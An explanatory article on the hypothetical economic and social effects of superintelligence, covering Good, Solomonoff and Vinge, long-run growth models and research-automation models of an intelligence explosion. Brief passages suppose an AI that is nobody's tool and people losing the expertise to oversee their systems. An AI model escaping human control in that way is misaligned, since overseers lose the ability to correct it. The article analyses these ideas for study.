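# Economic and social consequences of superintelligence that outpaces human research and planning

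## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, that outperforms large organisations of human experts at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that its effects would extend well beyond science: economies would grow faster than ever recorded, people would no longer be the only ones running organisations, and events would move too fast for anyone to forecast from past experience.

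The argument starts from the premise that new technology comes from searching a very large space of possible theorems, designs and experiments, which people search slowly and a superintelligence would search far faster. The conclusion is that patterns in economic life, society and history that depend on the human pace of discovery would fail. A reader can accept the premises and still reject the conclusion, because factories, hospitals and parliaments have to act on a discovery before it changes how anyone lives.

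### Where the argument comes from

The word "singularity" predates the argument about superintelligence. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark concerns only the pace of change and does not mention thinking machines.

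In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then that of a baby, and then that of a baby Newton. The engineers would finally teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it. Fields such as medicine would advance greatly from month to month, and machines might push human scientists into a secondary role. He also listed social effects: overpopulation as disease disappeared, unemployment as robots took over work, and machines giving political and economic advice to compensate for problems their existence had caused. He thought it possible, though less likely than not, that machine intelligence would reach a ceiling well below gifted humans. An editor of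 the volume added that some problems might delay even a very capable machine for a very long time.

Three years later, Good (1965) gave the idea the form most people now know in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that this would "transform society in an unimaginable way". His dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the first paper, and in the second he thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century.

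Good had no equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied two. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of inductive inference, let $c$ stand for the size of the computer science community, human and machine together, and $x$ for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, at the moment when the machines match the human community. With $s$ as the yearly rate of spending on machines (he wrote $R$):

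$$\frac{dc}{dt} = s\,x, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

Money buys machine researchers in proportion to what a dollar buys, and researchers improve what a dollar buys in proportion to their number. Solomonoff set $A$ at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he saw around him. Combining the two equations gives

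$$\frac{dc}{dt} = s + \frac{A}{2}\,(c^2 - 1)$$

Growth now depends on the square of the community's size, and $c$ reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes 4.62 years if $s = 1$, which is enough to buy a second research community in one year at the starting price. It takes 11.11 years if $s = 0.1$ and 21.51 years if $s = 0.01$, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

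Solomonoff did not believe the infinity his equations produced. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting cheaper at a steady rate, which until then had required a radically new technology each time. His second equation also leaves out diminishing returns, since doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress however much the field has already found. He settled for a research community at least 100 times larger within about 11 years, and then asked how that would affect everyone else. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and digital computers all arriving in one year instead of over a century. Their slow introduction had given people time to adapt technology and culture to each other, and he thought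 people had still managed nuclear energy badly.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added the claim about knowledge in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a point at which "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many retellings omit this condition.

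### What each step assumes

The idea of invention as search also comes from Vinge. Natural selection tests variants in the real world by letting them live or die. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. On this view, a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals.

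The search spaces are large. A protein chain of 100 links, drawn from 20 kinds of amino acid, has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences, far too many for any person or machine to test one by one. Theory rules out most of them in advance, so the speed of a search depends on how well the searcher picks candidates, as well as on how many it can try and how much time and money each trial takes. A computer can check a formal proof without a physical experiment, and an engineer can simulate much of a bridge, but a drug has to be tested in patients. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make the same distinction between AI research, where software agents can quickly test a change and see the result, and fields such as biology, where real-world feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive. The word "search" therefore covers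 some work in which thinking causes nearly all of the delay and other work in which it causes little.

That matters for the second step, which blames the delay on people. People plainly cause some of it. Good pointed out that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, while machines could link up so tightly that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Solomonoff similarly argued that two scientists who work more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, while two who communicate very well produce far more, but that speech carries only a small part of what either knows. But even quicker thinkers would have to wait if their field needed a new telescope or the results of a ten-year trial.

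Judging the third step requires knowing how capable a system must be to count as a superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the threshold with a thought experiment. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years working on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't win by first building a superintelligence themselves. A program that is superhuman at only one thing, such as Go, does not count.

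The reasons for expecting machines to reach such speeds are mostly ordinary properties of computers. Genewein and colleagues note that machines can take in several books in seconds, think faster or in parallel when they get more hardware, hold far more in working memory than people can, move to a better computer, and pool what they learn. Engineers can also copy a trained system along with everything it remembers. All of these advantages grow with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, because each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investors spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms need a third of the computing for the same result. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors multiply.

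An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It is one route to superintelligence, but the argument does not strictly need it, because a superintelligence that took thirty years to build would search just as fast. An explosion would, however, leave everyone else less time to prepare. Chan and colleagues name four things that could prevent or slow it. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out; experiments need computing power and data; some tasks may resist automation; and some processes, such as the months-long runs that train a new model, take a fixed amount of time.

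The fourth step is the longest, even if machines do make discoveries ten times faster. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible and urgent to prepare for, but they grant that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. These delays also fall unevenly. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Genewein and colleagues leave room for the view that AI will turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt.

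### Three conclusions

People who accept all four steps tend to announce a new economics, a new sociology and a new history together, but any of these claims could be true without the others.

The economic claim is about how fast output grows and who earns the income, and the sociological claim is about who acts, who decides and how they organise. Good's robots still took their orders from people, though he expected the machines that ran them to advise on policy. Chan and colleagues worry about a later stage, when people lose the expertise to oversee their systems and a state or company that can vastly out-think its rivals escapes the checks that used to constrain it. Genewein and colleagues speculate about societies made up of the machines themselves, which might be a huge collective of near-identical copies or something more like a market of specialists. The economic and sociological changes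 could happen separately, since a country could hand its decisions to machines while growing at 2% a year, or grow at 30% a year with the same voters and parliament.

The historical claim is that events come faster, people no longer direct them, and the past stops being a guide to what happens next. The last part is the hardest to define precisely, because the past was never a perfect guide. Ulam recalls that von Neumann, who knew history in great detail, very successfully forecast the politics that led to the Second World War and much of its fighting. But von Neumann then wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after 1945.

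"New" is also ambiguous. It can mean that familiar quantities take on unfamiliar values, so the old equations still work with different numbers, or that the equations themselves stop working. Solomonoff's paper fits the first meaning, because only his model's results are strange. Vinge meant the second. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), taken from a mailing-list debate with Vinge, the computer scientist Hal Finney explained what this second meaning implies. If posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects, we have no more hope of analysing a posthuman society than an insect has of understanding ours. Anyone who holds that view therefore cannot also forecast a growth rate.

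### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Economists usually adjust it for price changes when they measure growth. A theorem adds nothing to GDP until somebody sells something that depends on it.

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Growth of 30% would multiply output about sevenfold in seven and a half years, an increase that takes a century at 2%.

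Explosive growth means economic growth about ten times faster than today's, or roughly 30% a year or more. Growth at a steady 30% is still exponential, with a constant doubling time. In some models, including Solomonoff's, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. This is hyperbolic growth, which, unlike exponential growth, reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems, frictions typically slow growth into an S-curve long before then.

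Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and it is the usual measure of technical progress. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, hours worked grow 1%, and the stock of machines and buildings grows 3%, while workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital receive 40%. Economists weight each input's growth by its share of income, so labour and capital account for 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points of output growth, and TFP accounts for the other 1.2. An AI boom that consists mostly of building data centres would first raise capital's contribution to growth.

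The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In the example, it is 60%. It can fall while growth is high. If output doubles and the labour share halves, workers as a group earn the same as before, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Researchers cannot observe a superintelligence, so they cannot test the third step directly. They rely instead on historical records, models, and the weaker AI systems that already exist.

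| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth data | Whether growth has jumped before, and so whether a break would have precedents | Whether machines would cause the next jump |
| Formal growth models | Whether faster research, if it came, would raise growth or shift income | Whether the real economy meets the models' assumptions |
| Analysis of the research process | How much of the delay in discovery and adoption comes from human thinking | How far a superintelligence could redesign the process |
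| Observed AI research | Whether machines already search faster than people, and in which fields | Whether the gains carry over to fields with slow experiments |
| Trials, company data and national statistics | Whether faster work at the desk turns into more output | What systems much stronger than today's would do |
| Social theory | Which institutions depend on the human pace, and why | How quickly they would change |
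| Scenarios, surveys and market prices | What informed people expect of the whole chain | Whether they are right |

Evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. If a machine proved a thousand theorems overnight, that would be strong evidence for the claim about search, at least in mathematics, but GDP might not change. Likewise, flat GDP is only weak evidence against fast search, because a discovery can take years to become a product that people can buy.

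## What the long-run record of economic growth shows

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. When most people farmed, a doubling took roughly 900 years, and when they hunted and gathered, it took more than 200,000. The older figures are rough and mostly reflect population size, because until about two centuries ago extra food led to larger populations at much the same standard of living. Researchers broadly agree that growth sped up enormously, but they disagree about whether it did so in a few jumps or continuously, which affects how they expect machines to change growth.

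### Growth in jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a succession of economies. Each grew at its own constant rate until a faster one, which had started out tiny, overtook it. Hanson took his data from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who had combined estimates of population and income per head. He replaced the oldest population figures, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

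His first model simply adds four exponential terms together:

$$Y(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i\, 2^{\,t/D_i}$$

Here $Y$ is world output, $c_i$ is the starting size of each economy and $D_i$ is its doubling time. His preferred model has only three terms and combines an old economy $x$ with a new one $y$ as $(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$. If $a$ is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger $a$ makes the switch more abrupt, and an $a$ near zero makes it very gradual.

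| Economy | Doubling time, four-term model | Largest term from | Doubling time, preferred model | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear name | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson suspected that the 58-year term only helped the first model describe a slow transition. In the preferred model, $a$ is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He found this difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry.

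In Hanson's preferred model, each economy grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump were as large as one of the earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the jump would come, Hanson assumed the industrial economy would last for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting had. That gave 1976 or 1996, both past when he wrote, so he said only that the jump might come within a century.

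Estimates of the economy's next doubling time depend heavily on the modelling. In the mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, after revising the formula and the prehistoric data, he was giving a doubling time of days.

### Growth as a single accelerating curve

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) describes long-run growth as a single process in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The first link depends on inventing a plough taking the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, doubling the population doubles the number of inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

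Let $A$ be the level of technology and $p$ the population, on a fixed amount of land. Output is $A p^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less food than the last. People multiply until income per head falls to the level $\bar{y}$ at which births only just match deaths. This gives three equations:

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, \qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = g\,p, \qquad \frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

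The dots mean change per year, and $g$ is each person's research productivity. In the first equation, technology determines the population, and in the second, the population determines the growth rate of technology. Together they imply the third equation, in which the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Population growth was about half a percentage point per year faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the theory requires. Growth had also sped up before industrialization, averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600.

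Kremer's second test used the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut several populations off from one another. The theory implies that a larger region, which started with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and on the still smaller Flinders Island everyone had died out. If land area made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. Kremer's equation was less accurate at predicting population density. It gave 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, against an estimated 0.36. He acknowledged that the regions also differed in the quality of their land.

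In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and extended it until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed this was a joke. That date is now weeks away, the world's population is about eight billion, and population growth has roughly halved since the 1960s.

### Why the loop broke

The loop works only while extra output turns into extra people. Kremer explains that this stopped because a population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than families can expand, income per head starts to rise. Richer parents then have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. Average births per woman worldwide fell from nearly five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. New ideas kept coming, but they made people richer instead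 of more numerous, so the number of potential inventors stopped growing in step with output.

Machines could in principle replace the missing people. A reader commenting on *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that AI systems can copy themselves, so population would no longer be the main limit on growth. Owners could turn output into more computers within months, instead of waiting twenty years for a child to grow up. Ideas would raise output, output would be turned into machines, and the machines would produce more ideas, which is close to what Solomonoff's equations describe. This requires owners to keep reinvesting the output and machines to do everything that human inventors do. Kremer's evidence supports the link from human minds to ideas, but it can't show whether computers would produce ideas as people do, a question that economists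 study using growth models in which machines do the research.

### Roodman's projection

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve to world output instead of population. Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form his equation is

$$\frac{d \ln y}{dt} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks}$$

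The left side is the growth rate of output $y$. The constant $s$ reflects investment, and $\delta$ is depreciation. Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero and hyperbolic if $B$ is above zero. The shocks represent luck, such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data, whereas Roodman worked out how each shock would affect later growth.

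Roodman estimated $B$, which describes how strongly growth speeds up as output rises, at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving depreciation aside, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by almost half, so the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. In half of his simulated paths, output reaches infinity by 2047.

He did not expect infinite output, but he thought the result might point towards much faster growth, with AI the most plausible cause. He also saw serious problems with the fit. Actual output was progressively higher within the predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been progressively lower within it since 1960. Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate on such a curve equals $1/(B \times \text{years left})$, where the years left are those before output becomes infinite. A curve heading for infinity in 2047 should therefore have been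 growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged under 4%.

The curve also fits total output much better than income per head. When Roodman applied it to income per head, the typical simulation reached infinity before 6600 BC. That weakens the curve as a forecast of living standards, since most of the long acceleration came from population growth.

### How good are the data?

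Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, disputes that growth accelerated smoothly. Most people agree that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, and many theories can explain that. Kremer's distinctive claim is that growth had already been accelerating for thousands of years. The evidence is weakest for that earlier period, and Garfinkel doubts that it can show a steady acceleration. In the discussion under the paper, he said he would be surprised if one variable and a few constants could describe ten thousand years of such varied economies. He thinks early growth was more likely irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

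Estimates of early economic growth are very uncertain. Roodman used error ranges of plus or minus 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Nobody has measured income for many early dates, so Roodman assumed that it rose in line with population, while DeLong inferred it from population growth. Estimates can differ even on whether income rose or fell. Angus Maddison's figures, which Roodman used, show average income falling from $467 to $453 between AD 1 and 1000, while DeLong's method shows it rising from $404 to $494. One of Hanson's two oldest data points is a population of half a million, but Roodman checked its source and found that the density and land area given there multiply to nearly ten million.

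Kremer argues that random errors should hide his result rather than create it. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. He found the opposite. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results. Roodman raised all the early output figures by up to a factor of 2.7, then lowered them by as much, and his median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. These are good replies to random error and to errors that all lean the same way, but they don't address Garfinkel's worry that the real history had a different shape.

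Roodman conceded in the discussion that growth may have risen in episodes. He argued that this would not make another acceleration unlikely, since anyone who believes in jumps must ask whether there will be one more. Garfinkel accepted that this reasoning can put the odds of at least one more jump above 50 percent, though he gave less weight to extrapolation in general. Holden Karnofsky relies on the accelerating pattern in his own writing about this century, but he calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit for it in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes.

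### Two jumps and two steady centuries

Even perfect data would cover only two jumps in growth, those that came with farming and industry. Counting the spread of early humans as a third adds little, because Hanson had to compare it with the growth of animal brains. Historians also haven't agreed on what caused the jumps. The notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 online seminar on Nick Bostrom's book, point out that a good explanation would have to fit both jumps and explain why none happened in other centuries. Without such an explanation, nobody can say whether the conditions for another jump are in place. The two cases show that a jump is possible, but they are very weak evidence for predicting its size.

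The other main objection is that growth in rich countries has been steady. Income per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. Roodman replies that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. If population, capital and technology all depend on output, standard models almost never settle at a steady positive rate unless the modeller assumes one. Economists usually suggest population growth as the outside force that keeps growth steady, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The steady period could therefore be temporary. This is a fair point about theory, but two centuries of observation in a leading economy are better evidence of how modern economies behave than a guess about ancient Mesopotamia.

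Hanson's reading fits steady growth better, because it treats history as a series of economies, each growing at a constant rate until the next takes over. But his preferred fit put the world in the middle of a slow acceleration and implies that output should have been doubling about every 13 years in the early 2000s, whereas by conventional measures doubling took 19 years. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used DeLong's output series, which includes an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods.

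Some economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially even in normal times. In *Additive Growth*, Thomas Philippon (2023) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts match it too. On this view, growth rates should gradually fall. But Philippon also finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

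### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

The Industrial Revolution is the only jump in growth with reasonably good records. According to Kremer, growth in income per head rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. In his post *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), DeLong argues that the long nineteenth century was the singularity, and that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly.

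The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital, so labour's share of income fell. Wages caught up after 1840, which Allen attributes to investment finally growing fast enough to equip the workforce with the new machinery.

Towns and politics changed over a similar span. By 1851, more people in England and Wales lived in towns than in the countryside. Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no member of Parliament at the start of the 1830s. Many working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, about ninety years after the first large cotton mills opened. An economy growing 30% a year would double about 35 times in ninety years.

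The Industrial Revolution supports the claim that a new way of producing things can permanently raise growth and eventually change who holds power. It gives less support to the idea that workers would again catch up. Steam engines replaced muscle, but factories still needed people to run them, so owners had to hire more workers as they built more factories. A superintelligence would compete with people for mental work as well. Industrial workers could move from the loom to the office, but it is much less clear what work displaced office workers would move to.

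### How far extrapolation reaches

Projections based on largely the same historical record include infinite output around mid-century, doubling times of days or weeks, and slowly declining growth. The results depend more on the choice of curve than on any single data point, and each curve leaves something out. Roodman notes that the energy reaching the Earth limits what its economy can produce. When he let production use up natural resources in a related model, output rose steeply and then crashed to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, with collapse as possible as explosive growth.

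Growth after 1700 accelerated beyond anything people alive at the time had seen, so it is a mistake to argue, as many do, that a tenfold speedup is impossible because nobody alive today has seen one. But a curve fitted to past output can't be used to identify the cause of the next change, and none of the data comes from an economy in which machines did the research.

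## Growth models in which machines do the research

Kremer's loop of people, ideas and food broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. Economists can calculate what would happen if software supplied the missing inventors. They start from the idea production function, an equation for how fast research improves technology. The economist Charles Jones introduced the form most of them use in 1995:

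$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\,R^{a}A^{-b}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology $A$. On the right, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent $a$ is the return to effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume it is lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $b$ is 0.5 and technology becomes four times better, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate.

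The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the growth produced by a given amount of research halves roughly every 13 years.

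### Why growth is steady when people do the research

With ideas getting harder to find, technology can grow at a constant rate only if $R^a$ rises as fast as $A^b$. In terms of growth rates $g$, this means

$$g_A = \frac{a}{b}\,g_R = r\,g_R$$

The ratio $r$, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Effort is measured cumulatively because technology builds on all earlier research. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), for example, count 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people working for a year.

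For computer chips, $r$ is high even though research has become harder. Over four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 20 times, so $r$ is about 5. It is much lower for the economy as a whole. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of about 0.32 for total factor productivity in the United States. At that value, research effort growing 4% a year raises technology by about 1.3% a year.

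Neither value makes growth accelerate while people do the research, because a better chip does not create more chip designers. The number of researchers depends on the size of the population and on how many people firms and governments hire to do research. If that number stopped growing, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would gradually fall towards zero.

### Why growth can accelerate when software does the research

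Suppose AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software, and a company runs them on a fixed stock of computers. Let $S$ be the efficiency of the software. When $S$ doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to $S$. Putting $S$ in place of both $A$ and $R$ gives

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = c\,S^{\,a-b}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $a$ is larger than $b$, so that $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If $a$ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The table shows how long each doubling takes if $b$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

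| | $a$ = 0.75 ($r$ = 1.5) | $a$ = 0.5 ($r$ = 1) | $a$ = 0.35 ($r$ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.1 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.0 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 12 months | 30.6 months |
| First ten doublings together | 62 months | 120 months | 200 months |

With $a$ at 0.75, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 75 months. With $a$ at 0.35, each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before, so software keeps improving but there is no explosion, even though AI systems still do all the work.

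The ratio of $a$ to $b$ determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. If $a$ were 1.5 and $b$ were 1, $r$ would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 29% less time than the one before, and all of them would take 41 months in total.

Like Solomonoff, Ord does not take such infinities literally. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also shows that technology can eventually outgrow every exponential curve without becoming infinite at a finite date. This happens if its growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level of technology instead of with a power of it.

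Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. In the example with $r$ at 1.5, the ninth doubling takes three months. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can already take three months or more. To keep up with the example, developers would need to get several doublings from one training run, shorten the runs, or improve models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues say that shorter runs and improvements after training are possible, but that it is unclear how far either can go.

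### Estimates of r for AI software

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measure research effort by the number of published papers and compare it with how quickly the computing power needed for a given result fell. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

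Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, 1.40 for $a$ and 1.01 for $b$, to calculate how fast progress could become. They start from an estimate that better software alone now doubles training efficiency every four and a half months. With these averages, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so AI progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half of fully automated research. This assumes that $r$ stays constant and that nothing else slows research.

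The 17-month estimate depends heavily on $a$. If $a$ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, but economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps $a$ at or below 1. If $a$ and $b$ were both half as large, $r$ would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. Data from a period of steady growth can't separate the two exponents, because every pair with the same ratio fits equally well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as a task for future work.

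The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers within one field misses ideas borrowed from others. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection that came largely from computer vision. They think counting more academic research would raise the estimate of $r$, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. The estimates also measure the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns to research are on these two measures.

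It is also unclear how to count more intelligent researchers. A model that only counts copies would treat a vast number of mediocre researchers as better than one genius. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion", and suggests that it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower $r$. Greater intelligence might be extremely useful in research, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so $r$ could be lower if researchers measured progress by intelligence.

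### Whether computing power limits the loop

The equation for $S$ assumes that AI researchers can make progress without more computers, but they also need computers for experiments. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that accounts for this, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency improved about threefold a year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, these figures imply an $r$ of just under 1.

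Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return, 1.2 to 1.9, assume that computing and staff grow together. If only the number of researchers grows and computing for experiments stays fixed, the return in their simplest model falls to a third of that, or 0.4 to 0.6, all below 1. The same study can therefore support or undermine the case for an explosion, depending on how well researchers can make up for scarce computing power by thinking harder.

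Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from that study that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, which suggests that experiments need not grow that fast, but small experiments may miss what works only at large scale.

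Past software progress may have depended on growing computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help most in training very large models, and that most software progress may come from better data. If so, past growth overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of computers. But the article also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

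Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers. That would be much better evidence than any of these estimates, although testing whether a discovery works for the largest models would require enough computing power to train one.

### Chips and the wider economy

AI systems could also design better chips and help pay for more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put $r$ for chip technology at about 4, allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and say the $r$ values of linked loops can be added together. In what they call a rough research note, they estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots make the chips too. These estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows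 progress.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these links into a model of the whole economy. They describe research as an innovation network, in which an advance in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the technological feedback loop, better chips let a company run more AI researchers, who improve software, which lets the same chips run still more researchers. In the economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more computers, which do more work and raise output again. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

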